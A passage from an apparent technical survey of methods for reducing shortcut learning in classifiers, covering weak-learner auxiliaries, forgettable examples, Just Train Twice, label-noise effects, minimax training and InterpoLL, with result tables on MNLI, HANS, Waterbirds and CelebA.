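They chose the sample size and number of epochs without a group-labelled validation set. The auxiliary model had to classify 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and assign a probability above 0.9 to over 90% of its predictions. To meet these criteria on the question pairs in QQP, they trained it on 500 examples for four epochs.

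The table shows HANS accuracy for three ways of using the auxiliary. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b_y. Confidence regularisation trains the learner to match an ordinarily trained model's predictions, softened where the auxiliary is confident and right. Ordinary training scored 61.5%.

| Training method | Auxiliary built for word overlap | Auxiliary trained on 2,000 examples |
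|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 67.7 |

Knowing the shortcut in advance made hardly any difference here. But with the product of experts, ordinary accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, about two points lower than with the word-overlap auxiliary. Utama and colleagues suspected that their auxiliary picked up several shortcuts at once and so reduced the influence of more training examples.

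To remedy this, they gradually flattened the auxiliary's probabilities during training, so that the learner regained the examples it had been missing. With mild flattening, the product's MNLI accuracy recovered by 1.2 points, but its HANS accuracy fell to 66.8%. In a test on QQP, flattening the probabilities completely by the end of training returned performance on the misleading test set to its starting level, so a learner can evidently still pick up the shortcut late in training.

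A random sample of 2,000 examples might not always contain the shortcut clearly enough, but ten auxiliary models with different samples and starting weights were all more accurate on examples that a simple word-overlap model could solve (79% to 85%) than on the rest (56% to 59%). One further run learned nothing and scored 33%, but this kind of failure is easy to spot, and the run can be repeated with a new sample.

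Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved that the auxiliary's inaccurate confidence can damage the final model, and they got better results on misleading test sets after correcting it. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also warns that an overconfident auxiliary can mistake examples without a shortcut for majority examples. Utama and colleagues' rule guarantees overconfidence, because it requires 90% of predictions to exceed 0.9 from a model that is right at most 70% of the time. Such a model may still be better than an early checkpoint whose confidence is too low to have any effect.

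### Forgettable examples

Neither group compared a small auxiliary model with the learner's own record of mistakes. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) had already made this comparison in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. They used a concept from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018). *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* defines a *forgetting event* as a network misclassifying a training example that it had previously classified correctly. A *forgettable* example is one that the network forgets at least once or never learns. Finding these examples requires only a record of which predictions were right after each epoch.

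Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues first train BERT-base on the full dataset for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more. The second stage uses a smaller learning rate but the same loss function.

They collected forgettable examples from three models: BERT-base itself, a bag-of-words model that averages the word vectors of each sentence, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words in order. The last two are much smaller than BERT-base, and they trained for five epochs. The results on MNLI and HANS, in per cent, were:

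| Examples in the second stage | Number | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Random | 63,390 | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| BERT-base's own forgettable examples | 17,748 | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| The BiLSTM's | 46,740 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| The bag-of-words model's | 63,390 | 83.1 | 70.5 |

BERT-base's own record thus gave a gain of 6.0 points without a second model, compared with 7.6 points from the best auxiliary. The bag-of-words set still did significantly better when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut it to the size of BERT-base's, so the auxiliary's lead did not come only from having more examples.

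Word overlap in the sets suggests a reason. In MNLI as a whole, entailment pairs have an average overlap of 0.33, compared with 0.22 for other pairs (shared words as a fraction of all the words in the pair). In the bag-of-words model's forgettable set, entailment pairs have less overlap than other pairs, at 0.26 compared with 0.30. In BERT-base's set, both averages are 0.26, so the set removes the shortcut but does not reverse it. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that small models memorise less, which would leave more minority examples among their mistakes.

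BERT-base's forgettable examples also seem hard for other reasons. When BERT-base trained only on these examples, without the first stage, it scored 49.6% on MNLI, compared with 74.7% for a random set of the same size. But this comparison covers one dataset and one learner, and the 1.6-point gap on HANS is not much larger than the variation between runs.

Small models can also miss shortcuts. The bag-of-words set did not improve accuracy on the hard MNLI test set, where TinyBERT had not helped either. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then collected forgettable examples from a BiLSTM given only the hypothesis, and accuracy on the hard set rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. A generic weak model may detect word overlap but miss other shortcuts, in which case knowing the shortcut still helps.

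### Whether the learner shares the auxiliary's shortcut

Every method here that trains an auxiliary assumes that the learner would treat an example much as the auxiliary does. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They compared an ordinarily trained BERT-base with two kinds of auxiliary, TinyBERT and a BERT-base that saw only the hypothesis (or, on FEVER, only the claim).

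They took validation examples that both models classified correctly, removed the words one at a time, and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. This gave each model a list of numbers showing how much its answer depended on each word. The cosine similarity between the two lists measured how closely the models agreed on which words mattered. To set a threshold for "different", two annotators judged 1,000 examples, and their judgements closely matched the similarity scores.

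On MNLI, the main model and the auxiliary relied on different words in 32% of these examples, whichever auxiliary was used. On FEVER, the share was about a third with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT, which may explain why Sanh and colleagues' method did relatively poorly there. In one MNLI example, the auxiliary predicted contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT-base also used the relevant evidence, "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, even though the shortcut was available to it.

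Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting every example the auxiliary model gets right wastes training data, because the learner loses examples from which it would have learned the task. The models disagreed most often on entailment pairs and least often on contradictions, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest down-weighting examples less in classes where the learner tends to use different evidence from the auxiliary.

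When He and colleagues deleted every MNLI example that the hypothesis-only model got right, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 65.5%. When they used the product instead, which only reduces the influence of those examples, accuracy was 84.3%. Clark and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their method in effect shrinks the training set. They thought it would be better to make the learner solve the same examples by other means, but did not know how.

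The criticism has limits, some of which Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out. A learner that relies on different words from the auxiliary may be using a different shortcut. They also did not train a corrected model, so they did not measure how much the wasted examples reduced accuracy. And the annotators judged the lists of numbers, which supports the threshold but not the premise that removing a word shows how a model uses it. Even if we accept their results, the two models relied on similar words in about two thirds of the MNLI examples, which fits the finding that these methods improved HANS accuracy while lowering MNLI accuracy somewhat.

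Sanh and colleagues had already softened the problem by adding the ordinary loss, and Utama and colleagues by gradual flattening. Later work responds more directly. *Guide the Learner* (2023) adjusts the product of experts according to how similar the two models' word-level evidence is. *Explanation based Bias Decoupling Regularization for Natural Language Inference* (2024) tries to teach the learner which parts of an example are misleading instead of which examples are. *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2023) has the auxiliary set the example weights from the learner's current losses.

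The original weak-learner method still works reasonably well on the tests it was made for. When Korakakis and colleagues reran it in 2025, it raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 71.8%. But on a broader collection of language tests from unfamiliar domains, it averaged 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary training.

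## Just Train Twice: the errors of a briefly trained copy

A small auxiliary model can rely on different evidence from the learner, but a copy of the learner seems less likely to. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) uses a copy. It trains the same network twice with the ordinary loss, giving more weight in the second round to the examples the first network got wrong.

### The algorithm

1. Train a copy of the network on the full training set for T epochs.
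2. Run the copy on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ repeats of each example in the error set and one of every other example.
4. Train the final model on the new set, starting from the original pretrained weights.

The final model does not start from the copy's weights, so it doesn't inherit the shortcut the copy learned. With λ = 1, the method reduces to ERM.

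Liu and colleagues chose T and λ separately for each dataset:

| Dataset | T (epochs) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 |
| MNLI | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 |

Sixty epochs is a short run on Waterbirds because the dataset is small. With batches of 64 images, it takes about 4,500 updates, while a single epoch on CelebA, with batches of 128, takes about 1,270.

On Waterbirds, the copy and the final model both use a learning rate 100 times smaller than the tuned ERM model's and a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger. Liu and colleagues describe their method as free of the "artificial biasing" in Learning from Failure, and it does use an ordinary loss. But like short training, these settings make it harder for the copy to fit the minority images.

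### The 2021 results

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. CVaR DRO is another method that needs no group labels for training. At each step, it minimises the average loss over a fixed percentage of the examples, taking those with the highest current loss.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses group labels) |
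|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 75.9 (96.0) | 78.0 (91.2) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 64.4 (82.5) | 77.2 (85.1) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 68.0 (82.0) | 70.2 (80.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 60.5 (92.5) | 58.8 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

The ERM figure for Waterbirds is higher than the ones Sagawa and colleagues measured, probably because Liu and colleagues chose all its settings, including when to stop training, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

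Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO: 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is less impressive than it looks because group DRO trained on four groups there, while the test uses sixteen overlapping ones, and Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the two labels does about as well.

Just Train Twice also beat Learning from Failure on all four datasets. This doesn't show that a briefly trained copy is the better identifier, because the two methods also use their identifiers differently. Learning from Failure keeps changing the weights it gives to examples, while Just Train Twice selects one set of examples and keeps it fixed.

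Newer methods have overtaken both. In a 2026 comparison by Jo and colleagues, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 83.8% on Waterbirds, compared with above 90% for three methods that also use group labels only for validation.

### The contents of the error set

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check the examples the copy had misclassified. They computed recall and precision only for the worst group, the one on which ERM had the lowest test accuracy, not for all minority examples.

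| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

They also report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. From these figures it is possible to reconstruct roughly what the Waterbirds error set contained. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and a recall of 87.5% means that the copy misclassified 49 of them. Those 49 make up 19.1% of the error set, so the whole set has about 257 images. The enrichment figures then give the other groups:

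| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the group caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

(The counts add up to 258 because of rounding.)

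More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the right label. The copy also classified nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water correctly, so they are missing from the error set. Over both minority groups, recall is about 49% and precision about 46%. Kumar's blurring test had higher recall but lower precision.

Both kinds of mistake fit a bias towards the more common label, "landbird". About 72% of the images in the error set are waterbirds, compared with 23% of the training set.

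The CelebA error set shows the same pattern. Roughly three quarters of its about 14,000 images show blond women, and these are majority examples with the rarer label.

The pattern is more extreme on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues report an enrichment of about 8.5 for toxic comments and less than 0.1 for non-toxic ones, almost regardless of which identity a comment mentions. Combined with the recall figure, this means the copy labeled nearly everything "non-toxic", misclassifying about 96% of the toxic comments in these groups and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones. Its error set is close to a list of the toxic comments, which would explain why balancing the labels works about as well.

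The copy separated the groups least well on MNLI, which has no rare label. It misclassified about 30% of all training pairs, and the most enriched group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. Just Train Twice also closed the smallest share of the gap to group DRO on this dataset.

### Removing and swapping examples

If over half of the Waterbirds error set is "wrong", removing those images might be expected to help. Liu and colleagues tried this and several other changes to the error set:

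| Upweighted images on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original error set | 86.7% |
| Each image swapped for a random one from the same group | 86.0% |
| The error set without waterbirds on water | 80.7% |
| All true minority images and nothing else | 75.9% |

Removing the waterbirds on water lowered performance by six points. The method flags these images by mistake, since they fit the shortcut, but they help the final model because waterbirds are rare.

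The last row is more surprising, because Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight every minority image and no others. This is equivalent to an identifier with perfect recall and precision, yet it did almost 11 points worse than the copy's error set. The difference was even larger on CelebA, where it scored 57.2% compared with 81.1% for the error set.

The sizes of the groups probably explain this. Of the 240 minority images in Waterbirds, 184 are landbirds, so repeating all of them equally adds more than three landbirds for each waterbird. On CelebA, the minority examples are 71,629 women who are not blond and 1,387 blond men. Group DRO can correct for this imbalance because it treats each group separately, but an identifier that only sorts examples into minority and majority cannot, however accurate it is.

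The swap suggests that the group composition of the error set matters much more than which images it contains. But the test is weak for waterbirds on land, because 49 of the 56 were already in the set and a swap could change little.

Another experiment seems at first to contradict the result of the swap. Worst-group accuracy fell considerably when Liu and colleagues replaced the majority images in the error set with random majority images, but only slightly when they replaced the minority images with random minority images.

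But these replacements changed the proportions of the four groups. Nearly all of the majority images in the original error set are waterbirds, while 77% of randomly chosen majority images are landbirds. Based on the reconstructed counts, the replacement would reduce the share of waterbirds in the error set from 72% to about 31%. Liu and colleagues mention a change in label balance as one possible cause, and the swap within groups supports that explanation.

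All these experiments kept the other settings unchanged, including λ, which Liu and colleagues had tuned for the original error set. Retuning λ might reduce some of the losses.

### When to read the mistakes, and how often

The copy has to be trained for the right number of epochs. Liu and colleagues varied this number, T, from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds and found that the final model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. A copy trained too briefly has presumably not learned the shortcut well, so it also makes many mistakes on ordinary images. A copy trained too long starts to fit the minority images, so they drop out of the error set.

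In principle, once the final model's training is under way, its own current mistakes could replace the copy's error set. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by training the copy for 50 epochs as usual, then updating the error set at regular intervals from the final model's mistakes. They retuned all the settings for each interval.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
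|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates removed most of the benefit, and updating every 20 epochs was no better than ERM. Updating every 50 epochs scored two points higher than never updating, although a difference of that size may be chance.

The harm probably comes from images losing their extra weight once upweighting has worked. When the final model classifies a waterbird on land correctly, the image leaves the error set, and the model can then go back to using the background.

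CVaR DRO, which chooses its high-loss examples again at every step, shows this kind of instability. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among its chosen examples swung between 1% and 10%, compared with 19% in the fixed error set. At some points it upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why a fixed set works better, but the result suggests that a model's mistakes are most useful when they are recorded before the correction begins.

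### The need for group-labelled validation data

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but it needs them to choose T, λ, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by choosing the settings for average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies on the test set:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
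|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice has lower worst-group accuracy than an ERM model tuned with them, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Learning from Failure loses even more accuracy without group labels, although Nam and colleagues presented its weight as having no setting to tune. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker regularisation and longer training, and both make it easier for a network to fit the minority examples individually.

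Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion about the field as a whole in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They found that group labels matter much more for choosing between models than for training them, and that balancing the classes or groups could match the best methods of the time. But class balancing can't fully explain Just Train Twice's gains, because the method raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points on MNLI, where the classes are already balanced.

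Liu and colleagues reply that the validation set can be small. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, as good as with the full set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) was enough, giving 82.2% compared with 81.1% for the full set.

The figure of 119 depends on the makeup of the Waterbirds validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Jo and colleagues report that 133 of its 1,199 images are waterbirds on land, so a tenth of the set contains about 13. Finding that many in data with the training set's proportions would require labeling about 1,100 images. With only 13 images, a single one also changes the group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

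CelebA is better evidence for the reply, because blond men are nearly as rare in its validation set as in training. The 993 images would have included only about nine of them. But even a small validation set requires someone to know what the shortcut is, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Labelling the groups in the training data instead is also risky, because the labels can be wrong. Suppose that 5% of the images are minority examples and 10% of the background labels are incorrect. Then 4.5% of the images are minority examples with correct background labels, and 9.5% are majority examples whose wrong background labels make them look like minority ones, so about two thirds of the apparent minority examples actually belong to the majority.

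Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that, in a simplified model of the data, the benefit of balancing the groups shrinks gradually as more group labels are wrong. When half the labels are wrong, balancing is no better than ERM.

RAD resembles Just Train Twice but retrains only a network's last layer. It fits a linear classifier with a penalty strong enough to limit it to a few features, then upweights the examples this classifier gets wrong. RAD doesn't use group labels in training, so errors in those labels can't affect that step. On CelebA, it did better than methods that balance the groups once 10% of the group labels were wrong. It still needs a correctly labelled validation set for tuning.

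### Wrong class labels in the error set

Errors in the class labels are a more serious problem for Just Train Twice, because the error set collects them. FEVER pairs the claim that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968 with evidence that describes it as a 1998 single, but labels the pair "supports". A network correctly answered "refutes", so the example entered the error set and would have been repeated several times in the second round of training.

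This example comes from Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, who remove such examples before upweighting. They take the network's internal representation h of each example, just before the output layer, and measure its distance from the average of its labelled class y:

$$M(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(h-\mu_y)}$$

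Here μ_y is the class average and Σ_y describes how the class varies, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the class varies widely. A misclassified example that lies too far from its class stays in the training set but does not get extra weight.

The method flagged 2,077 examples as outliers in the FEVER error set and 1,821 in the MNLI one. Chen and colleagues checked random samples by hand and found 24 wrong labels among 100 outliers from FEVER, compared with one among 100 other examples. On MNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. Outliers are therefore more likely than other examples to be mislabeled, but most of the examples the filter removes have correct labels.

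| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Just Train Twice without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

The improvements on MNLI's worst group and on FEVER's average are statistically significant. There was no improvement on FEVER's worst group, which consists of claims that contain a negation and are supported by the evidence. Just Train Twice had hardly helped that group either.

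Cleaner labels may not have caused the gain on MNLI. Most of the removed examples were entailment pairs, and almost none came from the group that improved, neutral pairs with a negation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the outliers had been distorting the boundaries between the classes.

### How quickly wrong labels do damage

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the problem more directly by flipping a share of the training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the rows marked "uncertainty" are for the method proposed in that paper.

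| Dataset and method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, uncertainty | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
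| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, uncertainty | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, Just Train Twice did worse than ERM on Waterbirds. When 20% were wrong, even its average accuracy was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The upweighting factor shows how this can happen. If 20% of the 3,498 landbirds on land have the label "waterbird", that is about 700 images. Suppose that all of them enter the error set and that λ is 100. The final model is then trained on about 70,000 typical landbird images with the label "waterbird" and only 2,800 with the right label, so it learns to give the wrong answer. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the same calculation at 10% still gives a ratio of 11 wrong labels to each right one, yet average accuracy at 10% was 67.0%.

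Learning from Failure still performed well on Waterbirds, but its performance dropped sharply on CelebA with only 10% wrong labels, so the problem is not specific to Just Train Twice. Oh and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the labels in some human-annotated image datasets are wrong.

### Uncertainty instead of mistakes

Oh and colleagues replace the error set with the examples on which the identifier is most uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities p_k:

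$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is low when the network is confident and highest when it gives all classes the same probability. Unlike the loss, it does not depend on the example's label. Four images, with made-up probabilities, show what this changes:

| Image | Predicted probability of "landbird" | Label in the dataset | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.95 | Landbird | 0.05 | 0.20 |
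| Landbird on land, mislabelled | 0.95 | Waterbird | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Waterbird on land, network unsure | 0.60 | Waterbird | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Waterbird on land, network confident | 0.95 | Waterbird | 3.00 | 0.20 |

The new rule picks examples with high entropy, so it includes the waterbird on which the network is unsure and leaves out the mislabelled landbird, which has a high loss but low entropy.

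The last row shows the approach's weakness. A network that relies heavily on the background can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so its entropy is low despite the mistake. The identifier must also not memorise wrong labels, because a network becomes unsure about mislabelled images while fitting them.

Oh and colleagues therefore train the identifier differently from a plain copy. They use the generalised cross-entropy of Learning from Failure with q = 1 (up to a constant factor), which gives little weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability. They also add a term that penalises overconfident predictions, inject random noise during training, and average the outputs of several snapshots from the run. They then repeat the most uncertain examples and train the final model as usual.

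They also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, the shortcut cues tend to fail on the most uncertain examples. Wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but no more common among these uncertain ones. On Waterbirds with 30% wrong labels, up to 30% of the chosen images were true minority examples, compared with 5% of the training set. Without added label errors, the method was about two points worse than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and about equal on CelebA.

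### Correcting the labels first

Cleaning the labels before running Just Train Twice can reduce the influence of minority examples as well as mislabelled ones, because standard cleaning methods treat hard examples as possibly mislabelled. Ahn and Yun (2022), who report this problem in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, use entropy to favour the minority examples first and clean the labels afterwards.

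A loss designed to resist wrong labels does not solve the problem either, according to *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). As in Learning from Failure, the network's predictions differ from the wrong labels because it does not fit them, so the mislabeled examples still get extra weight.

Their remedy is to replace each example's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. RAD then computes its error set from the corrected labels. With 30% of the labels wrong on Waterbirds, plain RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% to 19.5%, but with the correction it was 86.9%.

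However, Stromberg and colleagues took the internal representation from a network trained on correct labels, and a user with noisy data may not have such a network. When Jo and colleagues trained the whole system on noisy labels, the same method fell to 68.9% at 30% label noise.

The vote also works only if most of an example's neighbours have the right label, which isn't the case when the errors are concentrated in one group. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two minority groups of Waterbirds. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%.

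POTER does not use an error set. It compares each training image with minority validation images that have the same class label, using features from a network pretrained on other data, and gives more weight to close matches. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it looks unlike the validation set's waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land had 10.2 times the average weight, and landbirds on land had 0.3 times.

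POTER reached 85.3% on Waterbirds with 30% of all labels wrong, and 78.3% with 60% of the labels in the minority groups wrong. It relies more on the validation set than Just Train Twice does, because it uses the group-labelled images to determine the training weights as well as the settings. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a minority group is missing from the validation set.

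## InterpoLL: one method run with six identifiers

Just Train Twice trains a whole copy of the learner to collect its mistakes. The learner also makes mistakes early in its own training, so the copy may be unnecessary. Korakakis and colleagues tested this most directly by running InterpoLL with six different identifiers while keeping the rest of the method the same. One of the six was the learner itself. The idea of using the learner's early losses came from minimax training, a method two of the same researchers published in 2023.

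### Minimax training

Korakakis and Vlachos first train BERT-base in the ordinary way for three epochs, so that it picks up the shortcuts. Then they add a second network g, with parameters φ, that gives each training example a weight:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\sum_i g_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Training alternates between updating the learner to lower the weighted loss and updating the weighting network to raise it, which shifts weight towards examples that are hard for the learner. The weighting network has only three layers, and its text input is an average of pretrained word vectors. It never learns to do natural language inference, so its information about which examples are hard comes from the learner's losses.

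Korakakis and Vlachos rescale the weights in each batch to average 1, then add 1 to every weight so that no example drops out. Without the added constant, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.1% on MNLI and from 72.8% to 69.9% on HANS.

They also varied how long the model trained normally at the start. Accuracy on HANS was highest after two or three epochs. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern, probably for the same reasons, when they varied the stopping epoch on Waterbirds. But the evidence for "two or three" comes from HANS, which was built to test a known shortcut, and someone with a new dataset would have no such test set to guide the choice.

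With three epochs of ordinary training first, the method raised HANS accuracy from 62.6% to 72.8% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.4% to 83.6%. Among HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 52.4% when the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise. It rose only from 10.8% to 20.2% when the hypothesis was a complete clause of the premise, such as "The actor slept" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

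This success is a little surprising, because Just Train Twice lost most of its benefit when Liu and colleagues kept refreshing the error set from the final model's current mistakes. The difference may be because the minimax weights depend on an example's words and label, and only indirectly on its current loss, so an example doesn't lose its extra weight as soon as the learner gets it right.

Korakakis and Vlachos list some weights from the end of training. The pair "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", a contradiction with complete word overlap, had a weight of 3.34. Entailments with high overlap had weights between 1.13 and 1.29. However, two of the four pairs listed as entailments are McCoy and colleagues' examples of *non*-entailment, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The list contains a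 mistake somewhere, so it is weak evidence that the weights are sensible.

### Blending majority and minority examples

InterpoLL does without example weights. An identifier first sorts the training set: examples it misclassifies count as minority and the rest as majority. Whenever a majority example x_i comes up in training, the method draws a random minority example x_j with the same label and blends the two internal representations:

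$$z_i=(1-\lambda)f(x_i)+\lambda f(x_j),\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

Here f(x) is the vector that BERT's last layer produces to summarize the input. The learner then predicts the label from z_i and updates all its parameters as usual. Minority examples go through unchanged.

A toy example shows why this could weaken a shortcut. Suppose the representation is just two numbers, one for how strongly the meaning of the sentences supports entailment and one for how strongly the shortcut does. An entailment pair with high word overlap is then (1, 1), and one with low overlap is (1, −1), because its meaning supports the label but the shortcut counts against it. With λ = 0.3, the first number in the blend is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, and the second is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The support from meaning is unchanged, while the support from the shortcut has fallen by more than half.

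The result depends on which examples the identifier puts in the minority set. The table uses the average value of λ, 0.25, and the same majority example.

| Example blended in | Its representation | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| A true minority example | (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) |
| A majority example that the identifier misclassified | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A contradiction with low overlap, wrongly labelled "entailment" | (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

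A false alarm therefore has no effect in this toy model. A wrong label does some harm, but the majority example always gets at least half the weight because λ never exceeds 0.5. Korakakis and colleagues found that this range for λ worked better on HANS than three alternatives that sometimes give the minority example more than half.

### The main results

For the main experiments, Korakakis and colleagues used TinyBERT as the identifier and BERT-base as the learner, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The FEVER and QQP columns show results on the test sets where the usual cues mislead, and "weak learner" is the method of Sanh and colleagues.

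| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | QQP | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 1.6 | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 63.5 ± 0.9 |
| Weak learner | 83.8 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.3 | 62.1 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.1 | 67.9 ± 0.7 |
| Minimax training | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.6 | 62.6 ± 0.5 | 53.8 ± 1.6 | 68.4 ± 0.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 62.3 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 0.6 | 69.9 ± 0.8 |
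| Group DRO | 84.3 ± 0.4 | 72.5 ± 0.6 | 64.1 ± 0.5 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 69.5 ± 0.9 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 0.7 | 68.7 ± 0.8 | 56.9 ± 1.0 | 73.9 ± 0.3 |

InterpoLL did best on every misleading test and lost almost nothing on ordinary MNLI. It also helped larger models, though less. HANS accuracy rose by 4.4 to 6.6 points for eight models with about 340 million to 3 billion parameters, compared with 13.2 points for BERT-base.

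Korakakis and colleagues do not split the HANS score into entailments and non-entailments. Doing so would be useful because, when Sanh and colleagues split theirs, they found a gain on one half and a loss on the other.

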